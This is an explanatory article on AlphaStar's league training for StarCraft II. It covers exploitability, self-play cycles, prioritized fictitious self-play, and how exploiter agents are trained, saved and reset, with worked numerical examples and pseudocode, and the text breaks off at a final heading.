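# Repeated exploitation in AlphaStar-style league training

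## StarCraft II, strategy cycles and what it means to exploit an agent

AlphaStar is a program built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to play the video game StarCraft II. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top tier of the game's official online ranking. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that it placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind used league training, in which a growing collection of agents play one another and some are trained only to find faults in the agent meant for play. The method addresses a recurring problem with game-playing programs, in which someone finds a trick that beats the program, the developers retrain the program to counter it, and someone finds another trick. It is unclear whether league training ends this cycle or only makes each new trick harder to find.

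### The game and one way to lose it

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game made by Blizzard Entertainment. Usually two players compete, each commanding one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) that have different units and buildings. Both start with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources that the player spends on more workers, buildings and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Spending on workers brings in more resources later but leaves less for an army now, so players must keep deciding how much to spend on each. They make these decisions with limited information, because a player sees only what their own units see and has to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is building. Both players act continuously rather than in turns, and a game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar has roughly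 10²⁶ possible choices at every step.

A photon cannon is a Protoss gun that cannot move, and most players build it to defend a base. A cannon rush uses it to attack. Nebu's *Game Guide*, a tutorial on Blizzard's site, describes the steps. The player builds a first pylon, which powers other Protoss buildings, and immediately sends a worker across the map. The player then builds a forge at home, which unlocks cannons, and a second pylon close to the enemy base. Next, the player adds cannons, each in range of those already standing, until they can fire on the opponent's buildings. A defender who scouts properly can stop the rush, leaving the attacker with cannons in the wrong place after spending the opening minutes on them, but one who notices too late may have no way to respond.

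A better economy and better control of a large army don't help a defender if a rush ends the game before there is an army. The outcome depends on whether the defender spots the rush and reacts correctly, so a much stronger player with a weakness there can lose to someone they would beat in almost any ordinary game. Computer players used to have many such weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of an early version, mentions that professionals had found it easy to beat AI systems by inventing ways to provoke their mistakes.

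The rush can itself be countered. According to *The art of cannon rushing*, a guide by a player, a Zerg who opens with an extra Hatchery to invest in economy is vulnerable to the attack. Against a Zerg who builds a Spawning Pool first, and so has fighting units sooner, at least one version of the rush is "completely ineffective", according to Liquipedia's *PartinG's "Adios Amigo" Cannon Rush (vs. Zerg)*. But the early Spawning Pool slows the Zerg economy, which gives a small advantage to a Protoss who never meant to rush. The best opening therefore depends on what the opponent is doing, which the opponent tries to hide.

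### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

In game theory, a game is zero-sum if whatever one side wins, the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan for playing, and a mixed strategy is a random choice among plans with fixed probabilities, for example playing a cannon rush in one game out of ten. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

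The payoff that equilibrium play gives a side in a zero-sum game is the value of the game. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the exploitability of a strategy as the difference between that value and the strategy's payoff against its worst-case opponent. In a symmetric game, where both sides have the same options, the value is zero, since any strategy that guaranteed a profit would be open to both players and they cannot both profit. (Protoss against Zerg is not symmetric. It becomes so if each pair of opponents plays twice and swaps sides, which is how *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) handles turn-based games.) Write u(y, x) for the average score of strategy y against strategy x. The exploitability of x in a symmetric zero-sum game is then

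E(x) = max u(y, x), taken over all strategies y,

which is just the average score of a best response to x. It cannot fall below zero, because an opponent who copies x already scores zero. It equals zero exactly when x is an equilibrium strategy.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The first of three agents always plays rock, the second plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the third plays all three equally often. The middle columns show the average score against each agent from playing the same move every time.

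| Agent's strategy | Reply: rock | Reply: paper | Reply: scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock in half the games, draws with paper in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter, for an average result of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. If a draw counts as half a win, that is a score of 62.5%. Mixing moves cannot score higher than the best single move, because a mixture's score is an average of the scores of its moves.

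The last row is the equilibrium, which on average only ties with every other agent, even one that always plays rock. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes an equilibrium in such a game as an agent, or a mixture of agents, that beats or ties every other agent, and treats it as a stand-in for "the best agent" in games that have none.

Exploitability is a blunt measure because it considers only an agent's worst case. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play. That program is as exploitable as one that resigns every game, since a best response beats both every time. Exploitability is also infeasible to compute exactly in big games, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree.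 Researchers can instead freeze the agent, train an adversary against it and record the adversary's score. A win proves that the agent has a weakness, but the score is only a lower bound on exploitability, because an adversary may lose only from having trained too little or in the wrong way.

### How self-play goes round in circles

The simplest way to train a game-playing agent without a teacher is self-play, in which the agent trains against the current version of itself. In the crudest form of self-play, each new version is a best response to the one before. If version 1 of a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock, version 2 always plays paper, version 3 always plays scissors, and version 4 always plays rock again.

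Every version wins all its games against its predecessor, but version 4 is identical to version 1 and loses every game to version 2. Each version in the series has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible value. A developer who tracked only the win rate against the previous version would mistake this cycle for perfect progress.

Balduzzi and colleagues trace the failure to an assumption behind self-play, that an agent which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in transitive games, which they define as games where each agent has a rating and the result of a match depends only on the difference between the two ratings. An agent that improves in such a game therefore improves against every opponent. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. It is also purely cyclic in their sense, because each strategy's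 wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others.

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In StarCraft, faster and more accurate unit control belongs mostly to the transitive part, because it helps against nearly any opponent. The choice between an early attack, an early defence and a bigger economy belongs largely to the cyclic part. Self-play improves transitive skills, but it can also cycle through strategies without making the agent stronger overall, and a developer can't tell from a rising win rate which of the two is happening.

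In the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind announced in January 2019, agents favoured cannon rushes and other risky quick attacks early in training and later dropped them. Later agents most likely learned to defend against these attacks, which is real progress. But an attack can also disappear as part of a cycle and return once agents lose the defence against it. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* describes this as forgetting, in which an agent that keeps improving against itself may lose the ability to beat its own earlier versions.

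In the rock-paper-scissors series, versions 1, 2 and 3 are each as exploitable as a strategy can be, but an agent that picked one of the three at random before every game would be playing the equilibrium. Training had produced every strategy needed for that mixture but kept only the latest. This is why leagues keep old versions as opponents, and most of the design of a league concerns which old versions to play and how often.

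### The loop of attack and repair

Repeated exploitation looks much like this cycle, with the difference that the attacker is a separate agent. It runs in four steps.

1. Developers train an agent until it plays well.
2. They freeze it, and an adversary that trains against it alone finds a way to beat it.
3. They repair the agent by training it against that adversary, which makes it a defended agent.
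4. They freeze the defended agent as well, and a newly trained adversary, one the agent never met in training, beats it in some other way.

Step 4 repeats step 2 with a different victim, so the developers go back to step 3. The adversary does not have to be good at the game. "Always paper" is a very weak strategy in general, with an exploitability of 1, but it wins every game against "always rock". Attack is therefore easier than defence, at least at the start, because the adversary needs only one weakness and the developers have to fix all of them.

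The loop has three possible outcomes, and which one occurs is an empirical question. One is endless cycling, as in the self-play example. Each repair undoes an earlier one, attacks from early rounds work again on late versions, and the tenth adversary takes no more training than the first.

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves to try, so it is harder to picture how repairs could gradually lengthen an attacker's search. This is easier to see with an agent that loses to 10 out of 1,000 possible openings and an attacker who tries openings in random order. The attacker needs about 91 attempts on average to find a winning one. If every repair closes one gap and opens no new one, then after nine repairs a single losing opening remains, and finding it takes about 500 attempts on average. Exploitability has not changed, because a best response uses the remaining opening, but the agent is much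 harder to beat for anyone who has to search for that opening. For this reason, Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training an adversary needs, alongside how much it wins.

Convergence means that exploitability falls towards zero, as it does from the top row of the table to the bottom. At zero, no adversary can average more than the value of the game, whatever its budget. Convergence is hard to recognise. An attacker who gives up after 100 openings fails nine times out of ten against the agent with one gap left, and the developers, who see only the failures, could easily believe that the agent had converged.

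### AlphaStar's league

League training moves the loop inside the training run, so developers don't have to wait for outsiders to find weaknesses. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 replays of human games. It then improved through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for winning) against opponents from the league. The league contains the agents that are still learning and frozen copies of earlier ones, called players. Vinyals and colleagues report almost 900 players after 44 days.

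There are three types of learning agent. Main agents train to beat everyone in the league, and DeepMind sent these agents to play against people. Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents, and then start afresh. League exploiters train to beat the whole league, looking for weaknesses that all its players share. DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps someone practise by exposing their flaws, rather than trying to become the best player.

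The results of games within this league leave little doubt that StarCraft is non-transitive. Vinyals and colleagues looked for trios of players in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first, each at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 that included at least one exploiter, and around 200 made up of main agents alone. Some of that gap arises because nine of the twelve learning agents were exploiters, so most possible trios contain one. Even so, 200 is a small number, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones, which is evidence against simple cycling among them. This evidence covers only opponents from inside the league. The trio count doesn't indicate how a main agent that can no longer adapt would fare against an adversary trained against it from outside.

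## How the main agent's opponents are chosen

A main agent improves only through the games it plays, so its opponents determine which weaknesses it has a chance to fix. In AlphaStar, a central coordinator draws an opponent for each game using a table of estimated win rates between agents and players. *TStarBot-X* (2020), the paper on a later StarCraft II agent, explains that this works because the agent can treat the drawn opponent as part of the game's environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent then moves towards a best response to the mixture of opponents it faces. Self-play, fictitious self-play (FSP) and prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) are three ways of setting that mixture.

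### Self-play and fictitious self-play

AlphaStar has three main agents, one for each race, and in self-play the latest versions of all three play one another. The Protoss agent, for example, plays the current Terran and Zerg agents as well as itself. Its opponents stay close to its own level and get harder as it improves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) credits this natural curriculum for much of the success of self-play in chess and Go. But self-play includes no old versions, so it doesn't correct an agent that has forgotten how to beat one.

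FSP draws opponents uniformly from all past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, version 1 plays rock and version 2 plays paper, as in self-play. Version 3 trains against an even mixture of rock and paper, so its best reply is also paper. Against one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper, so suppose version 4 switches to scissors. Versions 5 and 6 also play scissors. An opponent facing a random draw from these six versions (one rock, two papers, three scissors) can average at most 1/6 of a point per game, whereas every version in the self-play series had an exploitability of 1.

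However, only the mixture has improved. Version 6 always plays scissors, and on its own it is as exploitable as version 1. Vinyals and colleagues note that FSP is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but that guarantee also applies to the mixture, not its latest version.

*GARIP* (2026) measures the benefit of fictitious play over naive self-play in Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with only 64 pure strategies to check. Over ten runs, naive self-play by a neural network produced an average strategy with an exploitability of 0.373, compared with 0.043 for fictitious play. This fictitious play used exact best responses, which nobody can compute in StarCraft.

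In a big league, FSP also wastes a lot of games. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the difference between the actual result and the one it predicted. An agent that beats an early version 99% of the time rarely predicts wrongly, so it learns little from those games. FSP also picks opponents that usually beat the agent no more often than opponents that rarely do. AlphaStar ran 16,000 matches at once for each learning agent. If it had used FSP alone with 900 players in the league, about 18 of those matches would have been against any given player, including one that the agent almost always lost to.

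A designer could favour recent versions instead. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) formulates FSP with an adjustable weight on each moment in an agent's past. The weights can be uniform or fade with age, and putting all the weight on the present gives self-play. With fading weights, the main agent would play fewer games against weak early versions. But age is a poor guide to difficulty in a league with exploiters, because a player saved weeks ago may still have a trick that works against the main agent.

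### Weighting opponents by win rate

PFSP uses the agent's win rates instead. For a learning agent A, it draws the frozen player B from a set of candidates with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]), summed over all candidates C,

where P[A beats B] is A's estimated chance of beating B, and f is a function that turns a win rate into a weight. Vinyals and colleagues use two such functions:

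f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first function, the default, gives the most weight to the opponents that are hardest for A to beat. The positive number p controls the strength of this weighting. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source reimplementation of the league, sets p to 2. The second function gives the most weight to opponents at A's level.

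Suppose A beats three candidates 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, f_hard assigns them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.07, gives the shares in the table. f_var assigns weights of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09.

| A's win rate against the opponent | Share of games under FSP | Under f_hard, p = 2 | Under f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
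| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The difference is larger in a big league. Suppose the league has 900 players, and the agent wins 95% of its games against 899 of them but only 10% against the other, an exploiter. Under FSP, the exploiter gets 1/900 of the games, or about 0.1%. Under f_hard with p = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.81 and the other players' weights are 0.0025 each, or about 2.25 in total, so the exploiter gets about 26% of the games. This share is sensitive to p. It would be about 2% with p = 1 and 99% with p = 4, which would leave the agent almost no practice against anyone else.

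The exploiter's share also shrinks automatically as the agent learns, so no developer has to decide when the weakness is fixed. The share falls to 10% when the agent wins half its games against the exploiter, and returns to 0.1%, the same as every other player's, when the agent wins 95%.

### Average performance and the worst case

Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation of max–min optimisation. FSP trains an agent to maximise its average win rate over the league, whereas max–min optimisation maximises its win rate against only its hardest opponent.

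These goals can conflict. In the league of 900, raising the win rate against the exploiter from 10% to 90% adds about 0.09 percentage points to the average win rate. Winning one more game in a thousand against each of the other 899 players adds about 0.10 points. An agent trained on the average therefore gains more from a tiny improvement against everyone else than from fixing a weakness that loses it nine games out of ten against the exploiter. Vinyals and colleagues also note that exploits are strong but rare, so training against a uniform mixture of opponents can leave them unaddressed.

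If the win-rate estimates are accurate, training with f_hard pushes the agent, on average, in the direction that reduces the sum of (1 − x)^(p+1) over all players, where x is the agent's win rate against each one. With p = 2, this is the sum of the cubed loss rates. The exploiter contributes 0.9³ = 0.729 to it, while the other 899 players together contribute about 0.11. As p grows, the sum depends increasingly on the opponent the agent does worst against, so f_hard is a "smooth approximation" of the max–min goal. At p = 0, all players count equally and PFSP becomes FSP.

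Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, contrast this with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly adds an approximate best response to a mixture of the policies found so far. They trained football-playing agents with both methods. PSRO drew opponents from a Nash equilibrium computed from the table of results between existing policies, which can leave many policies out. With PFSP, the aim was to beat every policy in the population. The difference matters for forgetting because a player that newer ones dominate has no place in the equilibrium. A PSRO learner could lose to that player without ever meeting it in training, whereas PFSP would give that player extra games.

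f_hard can favor opponents that are too strong for the agent to learn from. An agent that loses every game learns as little from the results as one that wins every game. AlphaStar therefore also uses f_var, which equals the variance of a win-or-loss result with win probability x. It is highest at 50% and zero at both ends. Main exploiters restart from an agent trained only to imitate people, so they use f_var when they need easier practice, and struggling main agents use it too. DI-engine applies it when a main agent draws another main agent that is much too strong for it. The agent then plays past versions of that opponent, mostly ones near its own level.

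### The main agent's mix of games

In AlphaStar's full league, 35% of a main agent's games were self-play and 50% were PFSP against all past players. The remaining 15% were PFSP games against past main exploiters and "forgotten" main players, meaning old versions of main agents that the agent could no longer beat. If none of these opponents was worth playing, the 15% went to self-play, so the split between self-play and PFSP was even.

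The last 15% of games guard against a repaired weakness coming back. Suppose a main exploiter discovers a cannon rush that beats the main agent nine times out of ten. The league saves a frozen copy of the exploiter, PFSP gives the copy a large share of games, and the agent learns to defend. Once the agent wins 95% of these games, the copy's share drops to about 0.1%, and the agent hardly practises the defence. The agent may then lose the defence while learning something else. But the copy is still in the league, and PFSP starts choosing it again when the agent's win rate against it falls.

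A short list makes this reaction stronger. If the league contains 100 past main exploiters, and the agent's win rate has fallen from 95% to 10% against one of them but is still 95% against the rest, f_hard with p = 2 gives that one about 77% of the games on a list of exploiters alone. That is 11.5% of all the agent's games. The same exploiter already gets about 13% through ordinary PFSP in a league of 900, so in total it would take up about a quarter of training.

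In DI-engine's version of this check, the code first tests whether the agent's win rate against any past main exploiter is below a threshold, which a comment puts at 30%. If so, it draws an opponent from the past main exploiters. Otherwise it looks for an old main player that the agent beats less than 70% of the time, and if there is none, it uses self-play. An exploiter that wins 60% of its games against the agent therefore doesn't trigger the extra practice, although ordinary PFSP still gives it a raised share of games. DeepMind's own code may differ in these details.

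PFSP depends on up-to-date win rates. Since f_hard(1) = 0, it never selects an opponent that the agent beats 100% of the time according to the win-rate table. If training games were the only source of estimates, that 100% would never change, even after the agent could no longer win. AlphaStar avoided this by running separate evaluator programs that played additional matches to keep the table current. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses a solution that takes less compute. It applies PFSP with the f_var weighting in a small strategy game, estimates each win rate from the last 32 games, and spreads 10% of the selection probability evenly across all old opponents so that each still turns up occasionally.

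### What the sampling rules changed in practice

DeepMind compared the rules in 2019 by training agents with each one and measuring two things. The first was an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, against a fixed set of test agents. These were 17 agents trained to follow chosen strategies, such as a cannon rush, along with 40 early players from the full league. The second was a measure of forgetting: the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over the training run. Vinyals and colleagues report these results:

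| Training opponents | Elo against test agents | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play made agents far stronger than FSP or PFSP did on their own, but it also made them forget. On average over the run, a self-play agent lost more often than it won against at least one of its own past versions. Elo alone would not have shown this, because a rating that combines results against many opponents can stay high despite a bad matchup with one of them. Adding PFSP removed most of the forgetting without making the agents weaker. The 21-point Elo difference between the mixture and pure self-play is negligible, so the argument for the mixture is the reduced forgetting shown in the second column.

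PFSP's advantage over FSP is less clear in this table. Its Elo was 130 points higher, but it did only one percentage point better on forgetting. In a more detailed analysis, Vinyals and colleagues found that PFSP did better than FSP on every measure they considered, including exploitability and relative population performance (the expected result when two populations each play their best mixture of members against the other).

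The experiment was much smaller than the full league, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and 10¹⁰ training steps. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second, the full 44-day run would be about 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps per agent, nearly twenty times as many. A short run probably favours self-play, which learns fast and has had little time to start cycling through the same strategies. A short run also leaves few old versions to choose from. The full league saved a copy of each main agent every 2 × 10⁹ steps, and at that rate a run of 10¹⁰ steps produces only five copies.

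More importantly, the training leagues contained only main agents. The best argument for f_hard is that it picks out a rare, strong exploiter from many easy opponents, but this experiment had no exploiters. The experiment is decent evidence that playing old versions reduces forgetting, but it hardly tests whether f_hard helps an agent learn to defend against new attacks.

Later comparisons haven't settled that either. *Syllabus* (2024), which describes a software library for training curricula, compared self-play, FSP and PFSP in a simple laser-tag game and found no difference in win rate against a random opponent. The paper suggests that longer training might be needed. The choice of test opponent may matter just as much, because a random opponent won't deliberately attack weaknesses, so an agent can beat it while still having many.

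In July 2026, *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) reported a better test, using a simplified fighting game whose attacks and movements counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers compared agents trained with PFSP sampling over past versions, with two variants of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with EMAgnet, which holds an agent close to a running average of its own earlier weights. They then froze every finished agent and trained three new adversaries against each. The PFSP agents beat all the others in direct matches. Against the new adversaries, they did significantly better than the EMAgnet agents, but their results were not significantly different from those of either PPO variant. The EMAgnet agents were the most consistently exploited, even though they had beaten both PPO variants in direct matches. Results against other trained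 agents were therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would resist an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

This result doesn't rule out an effect of PFSP on exploitability. With only five agents per method, a modest difference is hard to detect, and McDonald and colleagues warn that they tuned the methods only roughly. Their population also consisted of past versions with no exploiters, as in DeepMind's experiment.

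### Opponents that nobody has found

PFSP can only choose opponents from the league, so an agent never faces a strategy that no league player uses, whatever the choice of f and p. An agent could beat each of the 900 players in its league at least 95% of the time, which is very good by the max–min standard, and still lose every game to an opponent outside the league.

In both self-play and FSP, every opponent is a version of the agent itself, and these versions may never discover a strategy that takes many correct steps before it pays off. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds air units and uses them badly, it does worse than before, so training steers it back to ground units. It is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of actions needed to build air units and use them well. Its past versions won't have air units either,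 so changing how often it plays each of them can't teach it to defend against an air attack.

DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. Imitating human games gave AlphaStar varied starting strategies, and the exploiters trained to find new ways to beat the main agents.

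## How exploiters are trained, saved and reset

AlphaStar's league had twelve learning agents: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. All of them began as copies of the supervised agent, which Vinyals and colleagues trained only to imitate people. They trained it first on the full set of human replays, then on 16,000 winning games by very strong players. It ranked above 84% of human players and could build every unit in the game. The three types of agent differed in which opponents they played, when the league saved a copy of them, and how likely they were to be reset to the supervised agent afterwards.

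### Main exploiters

A main exploiter trains against the current main agents, which are still learning. When its chance of winning is below 20%, as it may well be after a reset, it plays half of its games against older saved versions of the main agents, sampled with the f_var weighting. Above 20%, it plays only the current main agents. In DI-engine's simpler reimplementation, an exploiter with a low win rate plays only older versions.

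The league's coordinator saves a frozen copy of the exploiter when it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ training steps if it has not done so by then. The coordinator then resets the exploiter to the supervised agent.

The requirement to beat all three main agents can delay fixing a weakness in one of them. A Protoss exploiter that beats the Zerg main agent 95% of the time but the Terran one only 50% of the time has found a serious weakness, yet it keeps training until the time limit. The Zerg agent can't practise against the exploiter until the league saves it, because main agents play only one another and saved players.

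### League exploiters

A league exploiter trains against every saved player, including past exploiters, with opponents chosen by PFSP. This favours attacks on weaknesses that the whole league shares. For example, if no player has ever needed to defend against air units, a main exploiter might find the gap, but a league exploiter gets more reward for it because the attack works against everyone. The coordinator saves a copy of the league exploiter when it beats all saved players in more than 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps. The coordinator then resets the exploiter with a probability of 25% and otherwise lets it continue training.

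In the paper, a main agent's player number 40 dates from day 20, so 2 × 10⁹ steps took about 12 hours. A main exploiter was therefore reset after about a day at most. A league exploiter lasted about two days on average, which agrees with the estimate in *TStarBot-X*. But one in ten would go through eight saves in a row without a reset and train for more than four days.

These time limits also suggest how often exploiters succeeded. If every exploiter had run out of time, 44 days would have produced 88 players from each main agent and league exploiter and 44 from each main exploiter, or 924 in total. The league actually created almost 900. Early saves would have pushed the number above 924, so although the figures are rounded, few exploiters can have reached 70% before their time ran out.

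The league also saves unsuccessful exploiters. This wastes few of the main agent's games, because an exploiter that the main agent beats 95% of the time gets a tiny PFSP weight. But training an unsuccessful exploiter takes as much compute as training a successful one. Each of the twelve agents used 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks, for all 44 days. Three quarters of these 384 chips trained exploiters, which DeepMind never intended to play against people.

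### The league in pseudocode

The rules from the 2019 paper fit into one loop. "Human" stands for the supervised agent of the relevant race, and PFSP(S, f) draws an opponent from set S with weighting f.

```
league = {frozen copies of human}
start 3 main agents, 3 main exploiters and
      6 league exploiters as copies of human

repeat, with all 12 agents learning in parallel:

  choose an opponent for agent A:
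    A is a main agent:
      35%: a current main agent
      50%: PFSP(league, f_hard)
      15%: PFSP(past main exploiters and forgotten
                main players, f_hard)
           if none is worth playing: a current main agent
    A is a main exploiter:
      M = a current main agent
      if A beats M < 20% of the time, then half the time:
           PFSP(saved main agents, f_var)
      otherwise: M
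    A is a league exploiter:
      PFSP(league, f_hard)

  play the game
  update A to win more and to stay close to human
  update the table of win rates

  save and reset:
    main agent: every 2e9 steps, save; never reset
    main exploiter: if it beats all 3 main agents > 70%
                    or has trained for 4e9 steps,
                    save, then reset to human
    league exploiter: if it beats all of league > 70%
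                      or 2e9 steps after its last save,
                      save, then reset with probability 25%
```

### One exploit from discovery to repair

An example with invented numbers shows how these rules work together. On day 10, the league contains 200 players, including 30 past main exploiters. The Protoss main exploiter has just been reset to the supervised agent and wins 5% of its games against the current main agents. In one game out of 200, it builds Dark Templar, which are invisible to opponents that have no way to detect them. The supervised agent does this occasionally because human players do. With 16,000 matches running at once, about 80 include Dark Templar.

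The main agents rarely build detectors early, so the exploiter wins 40% of the games in which it uses Dark Templar. Reinforcement learning makes the actions behind these wins more likely, so the exploiter uses Dark Templar more often. After eight hours its win rate passes 20%, and it stops playing older versions. After 18 hours it beats the Protoss, Terran and Zerg main agents in 85%, 80% and 75% of games. The coordinator saves a copy, D, and resets the exploiter.

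The Protoss main agent can practise against the attack for the first time. Suppose it beats each of the other 200 players 95% of the time and PFSP uses p = 2. Suppose also that, as in DI-engine, the extra 15% of games goes to past exploiters only while the agent wins less than 30% of its games against one of them. D's share of the agent's games then changes as follows.

| Agent's win rate against D | D's PFSP weight | D's share of the agent's games |
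|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.72 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 17% |
| 80% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.2% |

At the start, the agent plays about 6,900 of its 16,000 simultaneous matches against D. It learns to build detectors early, and within a few days it almost never plays D.

Meanwhile, the exploiter has started again. While the main agent's defence is weak, the exploiter may well rediscover the Dark Templar attack, which adds a near copy of D to the league. Once the defence works, Dark Templar stop winning and some other opening does better. Suppose the main agent, playing Protoss, now spends so much on early detectors that it has few fighting units four minutes into the game. The next exploiter attacks then with cheap ground troops and wins 75% of the time. The main agent then plays about 40% of its games against this exploiter's saved copy, E.

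The easiest way for the agent to respond to E is to stop building detectors, but this brings back the first weakness. If it does, its win rate against E might rise to 80% while its win rate against D falls from 95% to 60%. D's weight then rises from 0.0025 to 0.16, and D gets 11% of the games again, compared with 3% for E. The agent therefore needs a strategy that works against both, such as scouting first and building detectors only when it sees signs of Dark Templar.

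The example ends well only if the agent can learn to scout. The rules can't guarantee that it finds one style of play that handles every past exploit.

### Why exploiters can be fragile, and why they start again

D would lose to any player that routinely builds a detector, but this doesn't matter for its role, which is to give the main agent practice against the attack. A fragile attacker does that as well as a robust one. An exploiter that had to withstand every other player would also need most of its day of training to learn to defend, as main agents do over 44 days.

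The resets address a different problem. Reinforcement learning narrows what an agent does. According to DeepMind, some strategies are easier to improve than others, so an agent practises those and abandons the rest, which then look even worse because it plays them badly. An exploiter that continued from D would build Dark Templar in almost every game, and against a repaired main agent it would probably adjust the timing of the same attack. Resetting to the supervised agent restores the whole range of human openings. Vinyals and colleagues found that exploiters, unlike the main agents, quickly tried different combinations of units during training.

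A reset also erases everything the exploiter has learned about controlling its units, so the exploiter has to catch up with opponents that have kept training. AlphaStar's exploiters had a strong starting point and enough computing power to do much of this in a day or two. In 2020, the *TStarBot-X* team at the Chinese company Tencent lacked both. Their league processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed, so exploiter periods of the original length would have taken more than ten days each. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. Resetting therefore helps only if an exploiter can become strong enough to threaten the main agent again before its period ends. Later designs try to speed this up. For instance, *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) proposes rewarding the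 exploiter for positions that the main agent itself rates as bad.

### How human play limits the search

AlphaStar's training uses human games in three ways. Every agent starts from a supervised agent trained on those games. Throughout reinforcement learning, a penalty applies whenever an agent's action probabilities differ from the supervised agent's. Main agents also get extra rewards for following a strategy statistic z, which summarises the first 20 units and buildings of a randomly chosen human game and everything the player made in it. According to *TStarBot-X*, AlphaStar's exploiters don't use z.

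DeepMind measured the value of each in 2019, in the same small setup as its comparison of sampling rules:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

The penalty added 380 points, far more than the 84 that reinforcement learning added without it. The agent trained without human games scored 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer player. Some of the test opponents followed human strategies, which may have favoured agents that had practised them, but that can't explain such a low score. DeepMind concluded that without prior knowledge, even a league full of exploiters would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies.

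The same help limits what exploiters can find. An exploiter has to play an attack by chance before it can improve it. If the supervised agent plays an opening once in 1,000 games, about 16 of the exploiter's 16,000 simultaneous matches will feature it. But if an attack takes 20 unusual decisions, each with a 10% chance, and brings no benefit until all 20 are made, the chance of seeing it in a given game is 10⁻²⁰. No league will play enough games to find it that way. Attacks that bring a little benefit at each step are much easier to find, even when people never use them.

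The penalty adds a second restriction. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. One form of it is

Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_human(a)), summed over all actions a,

where π(a) is the agent's probability of choosing action a and π_human(a) is the supervised agent's. If the agent always chooses an action that the supervised agent picks half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7. For an action that the supervised agent picks once in 1,000 times, it is log 1,000, or about 6.9. An exploiter can still learn the rare action, but the extra wins have to outweigh a penalty ten times as large.

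The human replays came from players in the top 22%, so they contain few of the odd, bad-looking attacks that only weaker players try. Main agents share the exploiters' starting point and penalty, so they are unlikely to have faced the attacks that exploiters are unlikely to find.

*TStarBot-X* offers some evidence that the starting point affects what exploiters discover. The team adapted its supervised agent to six groups of human games, each featuring a particular unit or tactic, and started different exploiters from the six versions. In week-long runs, these exploiters used a wider range of units than those in a copy of AlphaStar's league, and the resulting main agents were stronger. The team also changed how exploiters reset, so the starting points may not account for all of the improvement.

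Even so, a league can do more than copy people. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player, called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual". But he was describing play that training had found, and it is much harder to judge which strategies training missed.

### What exploiters added in DeepMind's tests

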